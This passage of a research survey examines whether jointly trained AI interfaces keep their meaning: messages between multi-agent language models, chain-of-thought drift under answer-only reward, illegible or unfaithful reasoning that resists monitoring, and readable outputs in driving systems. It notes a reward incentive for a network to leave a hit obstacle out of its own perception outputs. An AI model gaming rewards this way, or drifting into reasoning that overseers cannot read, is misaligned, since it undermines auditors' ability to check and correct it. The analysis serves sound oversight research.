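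The researchers also ran the trained system with two search models it had not trained with, and it still scored slightly higher than the best competing system in most comparisons. This is indirect evidence that the rewriter's sub-questions are not a code that works with only one search model. However, the lead on HotpotQA shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7 with one of the new search models and 1.4 with the other, so the system may have adapted somewhat to the original search model.

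### Tracing an answer back to a criticism

When every role gets the same score, a good message in a failed attempt earns the same low reward as a bad one. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates each message's contribution. Its team of models solves mathematics and common-sense questions with a generator that drafts a solution, a verifier that criticises it and a refiner that writes the final version.

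For each training question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three criticisms of each draft, and the refiner writes three final versions for each criticism, for a total of 27 final versions. A final version scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A criticism's score is the average of its three final versions' scores, and a draft's score is the average of its three criticisms' scores. Messages that score above 0.5 become good examples for further training, and the rest become bad ones.

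Suppose a draft contains an arithmetic slip and receives these three criticisms:

| Criticism | Correct final answers | Value | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the slip | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Bad example |
| Blames a correct step, so the refiner redoes everything | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | Good example |
| Finds nothing wrong | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | Bad example |

Here the verifier learns to prefer the false criticism. This should be the exception, since true criticisms probably help the refiner more often than false ones. But the method rewards criticisms for being useful, so it favors true ones only to the extent that their being true helps the refiner.

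MALT's reward has no readability term, but its training limits how far the messages can drift from the original model's writing, because the original model wrote every training example and there is only one round of sampling. The preference training used for the verifier and refiner also compares each model with a frozen copy of itself.

The trained team answered 57.25% of the questions correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.50% for an untrained team. Both figures use a majority vote over three attempts. Without voting, training made almost no difference (52.25% against 51.75%).

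Motwani and colleagues also replaced one trained model at a time with its untrained version. They did this to show that training helps in every role, but the swap also tests whether a model that wasn't trained with the others can use their messages.

| Team, with voting | GSM8K (school maths) | CSQA (common sense) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None trained | 87.00% | 79.00% | 53.50% |
| All but the refiner trained | 86.25% | 75.50% | 55.25% |
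| All but the verifier trained | 85.75% | 76.75% | 54.50% |
| All trained | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |

An untrained refiner did no better with trained partners than with untrained ones on two of the three sets. This is consistent with the drafts and criticisms having come to suit readers trained alongside them, like the captions that helped a trained listener but not a person. The evidence is weak, since the untrained team's scores varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. The untrained refiner may also be bad at using good criticism.

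Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, train a group of models that debate. Each model answers the question, reads everyone's answers and tries again. A separate scoring model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The reward for an answer at turn $t$ combines its own score $v_t$ with the group's average scores $\bar v_{t'}$ at later turns:

$$R_t = \frac{v_t + \sum_{t' > t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{t'-t}}$$

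The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. With two turns and $\gamma = 1$, a first answer that scores 0.4 and is followed by second answers averaging 0.8 gets a reward of 0.6, the average of the two. The model therefore gets credit for helping the others, regardless of what in its answer helped. The main restraint on the wording is a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

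The researchers use a simple game to argue for training all the models at once. In this game, offering a partial idea immediately lowers a model's reward, and doing so is worthwhile only if its partner is likely to contribute too. A model that trains with a fixed, uncooperative partner learns to work alone, while two models that train together can learn to cooperate. This is a good argument for joint training, but the same mutual adaptation also lets two models settle on meanings that nobody else shares.

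### Rewarding readable messages

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, put readability into the reward itself. In some of their tasks, two agents each hold half of the information needed to answer a question, so they have to exchange it. In others, one agent solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. A conversation $\tau$ earns

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}} \frac{\text{length of } \tau}{\text{longest sampled length}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{loss}}}{\max_k \mathcal{L}(\tau_k)}$$

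The loss $\mathcal{L}(\tau_k)$ measures how improbable message $k$ is under the original model. The score uses the maximum loss across messages, so one garbled message gives the whole conversation a bad score.

A longer conversation can earn a higher reward than a shorter one if it is more readable. Suppose two conversations both reach the correct answer, with $\lambda_{\text{token}} = 0.6$ and $\lambda_{\text{loss}} = 1$, the values for the information tasks. The first is half as long as the longest sample, and its worst message has a loss of 2, so it earns $1 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2$. The second is a quarter as long as the longest sample, but its worst message has a loss of 4, so it earns $1 - 0.15 + 0.25 = 1.1$.

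The researchers removed one term at a time. The table shows results for their strongest training method on an information task (2WikiMultiHopQA) and on science questions with a critic (ARC-C).

| Reward | Information task, score | Tokens | Science questions, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 74.2 | 55 | 77.1% | 88 |
| No penalty for length | 63.5 | 220 | 76.9% | 355 |
| No readability term | 66.7 | 38 | 76.3% | 63 |

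Dropping the readability term lowered the task score in all six comparisons across three training methods and two tasks, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. In the translation game, rewarding probable English also improved the final German. In both cases, some pressure towards ordinary text seems to have helped the agents.

In one pair of sample conversations, the agents had to decide which of two films was newer, and each knew one release date. Both teams answered correctly, but their messages differed. The team trained with the readability term exchanged small lists that gave a film's title next to its year. In the team trained without it, the first agent sent just "1968" and the title of the other film, its guess at the answer. A reader would naturally conclude that the guessed film came out in 1968, but it came out in 2011.

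The reward, the prompts and the first round of training all contribute to these clipped messages. The prompts tell the agents that "Natural language is suitable for human, but not for you", and the first round of training deliberately mixes in formats such as lists and code. The readability term therefore conflicts with instructions to avoid ordinary language. It is also only a proxy for what a person could understand, and a fluent message can still be false, as in the translation game.

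### What answer scores leave open

The evidence for MMOA-RAG is answer scores and one worked example. *Optima* reports task scores, message lengths and sample conversations. Neither paper compares the messages with human labels before and after training. *MALT* goes a little further by having GPT-4 rate the team's work at each turn. On MATH, correctness rose from 53.50% after the draft to 55.75% after the criticism and 57.25% at the end. These ratings cover only the trained team, so they show that each turn improved the work but not whether training changed what a criticism means.

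Without these measurements, it is unclear whether the messages drifted. A better answer score can come from clearer messages, from messages that only a trained partner can interpret, or from a final model that no longer depends on them. A high score shows at most that the messages did not prevent the next model from doing its task.

A direct test of MMOA-RAG would be fairly easy. Chen and colleagues note that some question-answering datasets include passages marked as supporting the answer, which they chose not to use. Scoring the selector's lists against these passages before and after joint training would show whether "helpful" kept its meaning. For an *Optima* agent, one could check each message against the information the agent had been given.

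### Certifying words that two agents use alike

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of meaning that does not depend on the final task. Two agents are shown the same events and answer yes, no or neutral to whether a term applies to each event. A public ledger records every verdict. The agents contradict each other if one answers yes and the other answers no.

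Let $k$ be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite verdict, and $c$ the number of those that produced a contradiction. A small sample can make two agents look more alike than they are, so the test uses an upper confidence limit:

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c\,(1 - c/k) + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. The term passes if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave definite verdicts often enough. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 shared verdicts to pass, even if the agents never contradict each other. With 100 shared verdicts and one contradiction, $u$ is 4.4%, so the term passes. For important decisions, the agents use only certified terms.

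In simulations with six colour words, certifying words kept contradictions at about 2%. When the agents had moderately different meanings, it cut the rate from 7.4% to 2.1%, and an average of 2.6 of the six words were certified. When their meanings were random, no words were certified in 95 of 100 runs. When the researchers changed one agent's use of a word after certification, contradictions on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. The changed word was identified and removed when the words were tested again.

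The test on real language models was much smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on differently labelled examples of content moderation. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification. The other four were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderation team would almost certainly need. On 50 new events, the models contradicted each other in 5.3% of verdicts across all six terms and 2.6% across the two certified ones, a reduction of 51%. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so if the figure comes from a single pass, 2.6% is one or two contradictions.

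These models differed because the researchers trained them separately on different labels. Members of a team trained on a shared reward may instead agree with each other but differ from everyone else. The two translation agents that used "punk" for a child might well pass this test, since both would apply the word to the same pictures. An auditor could fix this by replacing one agent's verdicts with human ones, which would turn certification into a test for semantic drift.

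The procedure could still miss disagreements over phrases, because two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents use words in the test as they would during the task, and it doesn't show whether a certified word influences the decision.

### Errors that build up without training

Communication can also fail in teams of models that weren't trained together. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of agents that lose track of the task over a long conversation, confuse their roles, or say they have finished a job when they haven't. Zhou and colleagues call some of this semantic drift, although the models don't change.

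Errors that build up during a conversation need different repairs from drift caused by training. The errors should disappear when the agents start a new conversation, and a better summary of the task may prevent them. Drift from training is stored in the model's weights, so it can appear in the first message and returns in every new conversation. A trained team may have both problems, but researchers can separate them by comparing first messages before and after joint training, and by comparing the same model's early and late messages within a conversation.

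### Replacing the text with internal numbers

Zhou and colleagues conclude that language itself is part of the problem. A language model works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and converts them to words only to produce output. They describe this conversion as a function that maps many internal states to the same sentence. If one agent has the state $h$ and another reconstructs $\hat h$ from the sentence, $\hat h$ will almost never equal $h$, and the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert$ builds up over a conversation. They therefore ask whether agents should communicate in another form, such as by sending their vectors directly.

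The argument shows that text loses information, but not that the lost information matters. An agent that needs a release date does not need the rest of its partner's internal state. The formula also assumes that both agents represent things in the same way, so that one state can be meaningfully subtracted from the other. Two different models may not meet this assumption.

In driving networks, though, planners did much better with latent queries than with boxes. If language models gain as much from vector messages, training them on a reward for the final answer will also favour vector messages.

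If agents sent each other vectors, an engineer auditing the system could still record the numbers and replay a decision exactly, but a person could not read a message, compare it with the facts or write a corrected version. Finding the faulty agent and testing a repair would therefore become much harder. Engineers could train a separate module to translate each vector into a sentence for the log. But the next agent would never read that sentence, so the sentence would have no more influence on the decision than the boxes in PARA-Drive.

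## Reasoning text trained only on the final answer

Before answering a hard question, many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then produce the answer with that text as part of their input. The text is an interface between the reasoning and the answer, and is presented as the steps that led to that answer. The same network writes and reads the text, so every training update changes how it does both.

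*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that had learned to predict text and was then trained on maths, coding and logic problems. It received two equally weighted, rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its working between the right tags. Neither reward depended on what the working said. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

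The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt's reward with the group's average, as it did for the driving model AutoDrive-P3. An odd abbreviation that doesn't affect the result will appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the effects on it cancel on average. But if the wording changes by chance, the reward doesn't change it back. An abbreviation that helps the model even slightly should become more common, whether or not a person can read it.

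A penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model restrained R1-Zero a little. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. As in the round-trip translation experiment, the penalty probably limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall.

### Drift as distance from human writing

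Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove three theorems about training of this kind. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward.) For a question $x$, let $P(z,y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person writes the working $z$ and the answer $y$, and let $\pi(z,y \mid x)$ be the model's probability of writing the same. Language drift is the average over questions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

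$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Drift is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model assigns very low probability to text people would write. Nobody can compute $P$, so the theorems treat it as a fixed unknown.

Suppose reasoning in plain English and reasoning in a private shorthand both lead to the right answer, and people use plain English 99% of the time.

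| How often the model writes plain English | Reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.22 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6.78 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 13.62 |

Theorem 1 generalises this table by showing that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the answer. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller take the working that people are least likely to write for each question, attach the answer most likely to be right, and blend more and more of this pairing into the starting model. As they do so, the reward never falls and the drift grows without limit. The proof is close to the relabelling argument from the first section, restated in probabilities.

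The theorem shows what is possible under the reward, but a real training run may never produce anything close to it. The proof counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as a "run", even if gradient training would never produce that sequence. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

Theorem 2 covers supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example workings as well as answers. The examples act as an auxiliary loss on the interface. If the model's fit to them never gets worse during training, its drift stays below some finite bound, because a model that almost never wrote what the examples contain would fit them badly.

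A finite bound can still be too loose to guarantee readable text. It depends partly on the ratio of a text's probability among people to its probability among the examples. The bound uses the largest such ratio over all possible texts, which could be extremely large. And if the examples come from another model whose language has already drifted, a model that fits them well will reproduce the drift.

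### Does limiting drift have to cost reward?

Theorem 3 has the most worrying implication. Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \leq \delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \leq \epsilon} R(\pi)$$

Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without losing performance. The proof supports this less strongly than they suggest, because its result comes from the model's answers. People sometimes give wrong answers and a perfect model never does, so the formula divides a positive number by zero and the drift is infinite, however clear the model's reasoning is.

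An example shows how little this has to do with language. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model gets it right with probability $a$. When the model is right, its working is drawn from what people write when they are right, and likewise when it is wrong. Every sentence could have come from a person, yet the drift is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{a} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1-a}$$

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
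|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The theorem holds here, since a tighter drift limit always lowers accuracy, but the loss is tiny. A limit of 1 would exclude all three drifted models in the previous table and still let this model be right more than 99.999% of the time.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept to human working on a problem that people mostly get wrong, but still gave right answers, it would be putting wrong working in front of right answers, so the working would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could also write the correct working that a few people produce, and write it far more often than they do. If people are right 1% of the time and the model 99%, the drift is 4.5, twice that of the model that uses shorthand nine times out of ten, even though a person could follow every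 step of its working.

The definition mixes becoming hard to read with becoming more accurate than people. A useful version of the theorem would hold the answers fixed and measure only the working. It would also have to state how much performance is lost under a particular limit. Sullivan and Koller say that this loss probably varies by task, and they haven't yet tested the theorem in an experiment. The theorem also concerns the best of all possible models, whereas training can reach only some of them. In the translation game, pressure towards ordinary English improved both the English and the German.

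### Three small models learning arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller did run an experiment on the first two theorems. They used three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They trained each model with a reward for the final answer only and, separately, with supervised training on the written solutions. Each method used five random seeds per model, for 30 runs in all.

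Since drift can't be computed, they measured legibility instead. They cut each working at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed each fragment to three small instruction-trained models from outside the experiment. These models guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the working, whether or not that answer was right. The legibility columns below give the area between the two methods' curves, and a negative number means that answer-only training left the working harder to follow than supervised training did.

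| Model | Accuracy before | Answer-only reward | Supervised | Legibility, outside readers | Legibility, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The untrained models tended to answer and then make up new questions, so the "before" column counts an output as correct if either its first or last answer is right. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave nearly the same results for outside readers (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01).

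Qwen could already do most of the arithmetic. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, which Sullivan and Koller call sharpening existing behaviour. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and only their reasoning text became relatively hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task is novel to the model. The results are consistent with this, but they compare only one model with two others, and Qwen may differ from those two in more than its initial arithmetic ability.

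The supervised runs learned to imitate solutions written for people, so a negative score means the reasoning is less legible than theirs, not necessarily less legible than before training. The published samples are easy enough to read. In a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100 with 30% off, the reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", a small semantic drift, since the problem never gives the dog's price. In a problem about DVD sales, it began by restating the number of customers, which is clear but brings a reader no closer to the answer. Because the test cuts each text by length, such padding can lower the score even when nothing is obscure.

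In the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs followed each other's reasoning less well than supervised runs did, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each reward-trained run drifted in its own direction. They may be right, but the supervised runs had all imitated the same solutions, which would give them a common style. Reward-trained text was also harder than supervised text for outside readers, by a wider margin, so it may not have been especially hard for the other runs. Testing whether each run follows its own partial reasoning better than that of the other runs would help settle this.

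The working influenced the answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with working of similar length from a different question, the probability of the original answer fell by about 0.6 in the reward-trained Llama runs and about 0.9 in the Qwen runs. The answer might still depend mainly on the last line of the working, where the number usually appears.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek's models

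R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek's researchers first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the working}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance. In the experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. Sullivan and Koller regard the loss as consistent with Theorem 3.

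It is weak evidence about what is lost by making reasoning legible, because the reward measures only the share of words that are in English. A string of random English words would score 1, while a clear explanation that is 60% English and 40% Chinese would score 0.6. Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt that language mixing is always drift, because bilingual people do it too.

Rewarding answers can also push a model's reasoning towards more common languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning, models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their original training data, and performance fell severely in languages with little data. The reasoning may be fluent, but someone who asked a question in one of those languages might be unable to read it.

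### Strange passages in larger models

Some text from larger models is much odder than anything in the arithmetic experiment. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning, found during an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also summarise *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), which found apparently nonsensical stretches inside otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those stretches considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them. But the removal also left the models with text unlike what they were trained to continue, which could explain some of the drop.

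How common such text is remains disputed. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from hundreds of examples that most odd reasoning imitates human shorthand. It mainly discusses DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised length. On long logic puzzles, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens animal names. These abbreviations save almost no tokens, though they look like the start of an efficient private code. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage of shorthand took 89 tokens when written out in full. Some of the stray Chinese also contains a typing error that people make on phonetic keyboards, where two characters share a pronunciation. This suggests that the model is copying people's hurried notes, since a model inventing its own language would have no reason to produce that error.

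The essay acknowledges that early OpenAI reasoning models are different, and the comments below it are mostly about them. One commenter quotes a phrase from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another, who had helped to study o3's reasoning, reports that the repeated filler words came largely from later safety training, and that the stage that rewarded answers had given ordinary words new meanings. If so, the most quoted examples are poor evidence about answer-only reward, and the less conspicuous changes in meaning are better evidence. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the same discussion, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share in GPT-5. These were often sensible substitutes for English words.

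The commenters also disagree about Jose's results. The essay's author could not reproduce them convincingly, and another participant finds DeepSeek-R1's reasoning usually legible. They disagree most about how to interpret a model whose reasoning reads well. Readable reasoning might mean that answer-only reward doesn't change the model's language, that the developer trained the text directly, or that the model began from clean examples. Companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which, so comparisons between companies can't isolate the effect of the reward.

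*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained a model in several ways and had another language model grade how easy the reasoning was to follow. Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points from the starting model, and training for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. Their method for doing both averaged 94.1. The 2.1-point drop is in the direction Sullivan and Koller would expect, but small.

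Developers' own reports from 2026 also suggest that reasoning text is getting harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes its reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A specialist might still follow it, since jargon has established meanings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though without evidence of hidden codes.

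### Text that leaves out steps

Reasoning can also be hard to follow because the model skips steps, even if every sentence is ordinary English. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this in 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each trace and had them finish the problem. The score is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the portions, so it is high when the text supplies what a less capable reader needs.

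More accurate models tended to write less helpful text, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, and came eleventh of twelve for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third for helpfulness. The twelve models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation doesn't show that rewarding answers causes the omissions.

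These readers could see the problem, unlike those in the arithmetic experiment, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable. Neither test used human readers. A weak model may fail where a mathematician would fill in the gap without noticing it, or may handle text that would baffle a person. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports small informal tests of the second case, in which language models could answer questions from text rewritten in a dense mixture of abbreviations and symbols that people struggle to read. An automated reader's success therefore doesn't reliably show whether a person could audit the text.

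### Readable steps that do not drive the answer

Jose's deletions suggest that an answer can depend on illegible text, while the explanations of some driving models are clear but may not affect the output. Readers can see when text is illegible, but finding out that clear text has no effect takes an intervention.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter. If $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the steps so far and $R$ is the reward for the final answer, the importance of step $i$ is

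$$A_i = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_1, \dots, s_i] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}]$$

The researchers estimate each average by letting the model finish the problem many times from that point. If 40% of the continuations that start just before a step reach the right answer, and 90% of those that start just after it do, the step has an importance of 0.5. If the next step, a careful check of the arithmetic, leaves the figure at 90%, its importance is zero, although a reader might well think it decisive.

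Du and colleagues then tested whether a step's importance can be judged from the text. Training a model to do this helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong, but when the answer was right, the model's judgements stayed well short of the best achievable. An auditor reading successful reasoning would probably have similar trouble finding the steps that produced the answer, even if the language had not drifted.

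## What auditors need from an interface and what deployed systems offer

Every entry in a car's log may be accurate, and the decision before a crash may still have come from something else. Someone reading a correct chain of thought has much the same problem. How much this matters depends on which of the three audit tasks the reader is attempting.

### What each task requires of a log

The planner's output is $P(z, r)$, where $z$ is the readable interface, such as a list of boxes, and $r$ is everything else the planner receives, such as latent features, the car's speed and its memory of earlier moments.

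An investigator can reconstruct a decision from the boxes $z$ alone only if $P(z, r)$ is the same for every $r$ that could have accompanied them. Otherwise the log must include $r$ too. If $r$ is a grid the size of UniAD's, it holds 200 × 200 × 256 = 10.24 million numbers. At two bytes per number and ten grids a second, logging it takes about 205 megabytes a second. At the same precision and rate, a hundred boxes with ten numbers each would take 20 kilobytes a second.

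Engineers could instead keep the sensor recordings and the exact version of the network, and recompute the grid when they need it. If they compress the recordings, the recomputed numbers may differ slightly. Even a perfect replay shows only that the same inputs give the same plan, and doesn't show which inputs affected the plan.

To locate a faulty part, an investigator needs a reference that doesn't come from the suspected part, such as camera footage in which a person can measure where a cyclist was. The investigator also needs a record of the interface's units and definitions, and has to know whether the next part used the output, because an error in an unused output can't have caused the crash.

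To test a correction, the investigator must be able to enter a corrected value $z'$ and run everything downstream, which gives $P(z', r)$. A log alone doesn't allow this. The corrected value may also conflict with $r$, which may contain a second copy of the same fact, as in the concept models with a side channel. If the corrected box puts a car at 12 metres while the latent features still put it at 30, the planner receives a combination that may never have occurred in training.

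### An accurate log and the wrong repair

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 14 metres per second on a clear road brakes hard, and a van hits it from behind. The log contains a box for a pedestrian standing on the pavement 22 metres ahead, and the camera footage confirms the position to within 10 centimetres. No other object is nearby. The investigator concludes that the planner was too cautious about the pedestrian, and the manufacturer retrains it to react less to people standing beside the road.

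In this car, however, the planner reads only latent features, and a separate head produces the boxes. The car braked because the shadow of a footbridge produced features like those of a barrier. Engineers could have discovered this by replaying the moment and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Plan |
|---|---|
| None | Brake hard |
| Pedestrian's box deleted | Brake hard |
| Pedestrian edited out of the sensor data | Brake hard |
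| Shadow edited out of the sensor data | Drive on |

Deleting the box doesn't rule out the pedestrian as the cause of the braking, because the planner could still be reacting to the pedestrian through the features. In the last two rows, the car brakes when only the shadow is present and doesn't brake when only the pedestrian is, so the shadow is the cause.

The repair therefore left the fault in place and made the car drive less cautiously around people. Every log entry was correct, so more accurate boxes would not have prevented the mistake.

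### How companies describe their designs

Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, writes in *Compound AI* that the company's planner receives both latent features and decoded objects and maps. The decoded outputs also go to guardrails, which check the finished path against physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

Agarwal claims that this design gives "clearer attribution when something goes wrong" but reports no measurements. The claim depends on how much the planner uses the decoded objects. In the PARA-Drive experiments, adding a readable map barely improved a planner that already had latent features. Agarwal also writes that an end-to-end network with guardrails remains hard to inspect and validate. GM's system would be close to such a network if its planner learned to ignore the decoded objects. GM could test whether the planner uses them by moving a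 decoded object while holding the latent features fixed, and could publish how far the path moves.

Training might also affect the objects the network reports. GM uses perception outputs to calculate some rewards, including penalties for collisions. If those outputs come from the network being trained, the network avoids a penalty whenever they omit the obstacle it hit. A separate, frozen perception model would remove that incentive.

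Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components pass each other learned embeddings, with training signals flowing through the whole model. The model also produces readable objects, attributes and road elements. Waymo uses these to validate plans while the car is driving, to build simulations, and to score driving during training.

The objects may also influence the decision, since the component that produces them passes its outputs to the "world decoder" that proposes the car's path. Waymo doesn't report how much the path depends on them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's engineers can test whether that component finds every object in a known scene. This test measures the objects' accuracy, not their influence on the path.

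The readable outputs have a clearer role in checking proposed paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the world decoder that proposes the path also generates signals for validating it. If the layer relies on those signals, an object the model misses could also be missing from the check.

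Waymo's strongest published evidence is about how safely its cars drive. The slide presentation *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers, depending on severity, over more than 170 million driverless miles. These figures support the safety of the whole system, but they don't show whether the objects kept their accuracy under joint training.

The supplier Mobileye makes the strongest case for separate parts. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that engineers develop and refine independently. If the planner receives only human-readable outputs from perception, those outputs feed every decision, and training the planner separately can't change their meaning. But Mobileye doesn't specify what passes between the layers, and it describes its system as a blend that includes end-to-end learning.

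Mobileye's design also includes RSS, a set of hand-written safety rules. One of them, which the company's researchers published in 2017, sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car brakes at $B$ at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds and $a$, $b$ and $B$ equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 40 metres. If the front car was really travelling at 10 metres per second, the minimum distance should have been 59 metres. An auditor can correct the speed and repeat the calculation by hand, but cannot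 do this with a latent feature. The rule still depends on perception to supply the right speed.

Mobileye's published arguments for separate parts are mostly about performance. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) shows cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training meaningful components. This result about data doesn't establish that a log from separate components explains a crash. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving?* is more relevant. It argues that engineers must carefully balance every update to a single huge network. A repair to one behaviour could upset another, so testing a correction would mean retesting the whole car.

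Tesla takes the opposite approach. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, by its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), describes one network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Engineers can prompt the same network to output objects, traffic lights, a 3D map of occupied space or an explanation in words. These outputs help with debugging, and training on them can improve the driving, but Elluswamy calls everything except the control actions "auxiliary". So the readable outputs neither feed into the driving decision nor check it. The exception is reasoning text that the network can write before acting in difficult situations. As with Alpamayo's explanations, this raises the question of how much the text influences the action.

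Elluswamy argues that the old interface between perception and planning was poorly defined and lost critical information, including uncertainty. The comparisons between boxes and latent queries support this. He also suggests that the extra outputs give some guarantees about safety, which is harder to accept because a network that can output a pedestrian detection on request may still steer without using that information. The talk supports its claims with example videos and doesn't measure whether the network uses such information when steering.

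Wayve, a British company that also favours end-to-end driving, has published less about its readable outputs. A news report by Shirouzu describes a driving engine that produces a "safety map" and identifies safe paths. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but no details of how it works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the map restricts the car's path or only describes the scene.

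### What the rules require

The most important new rule is a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

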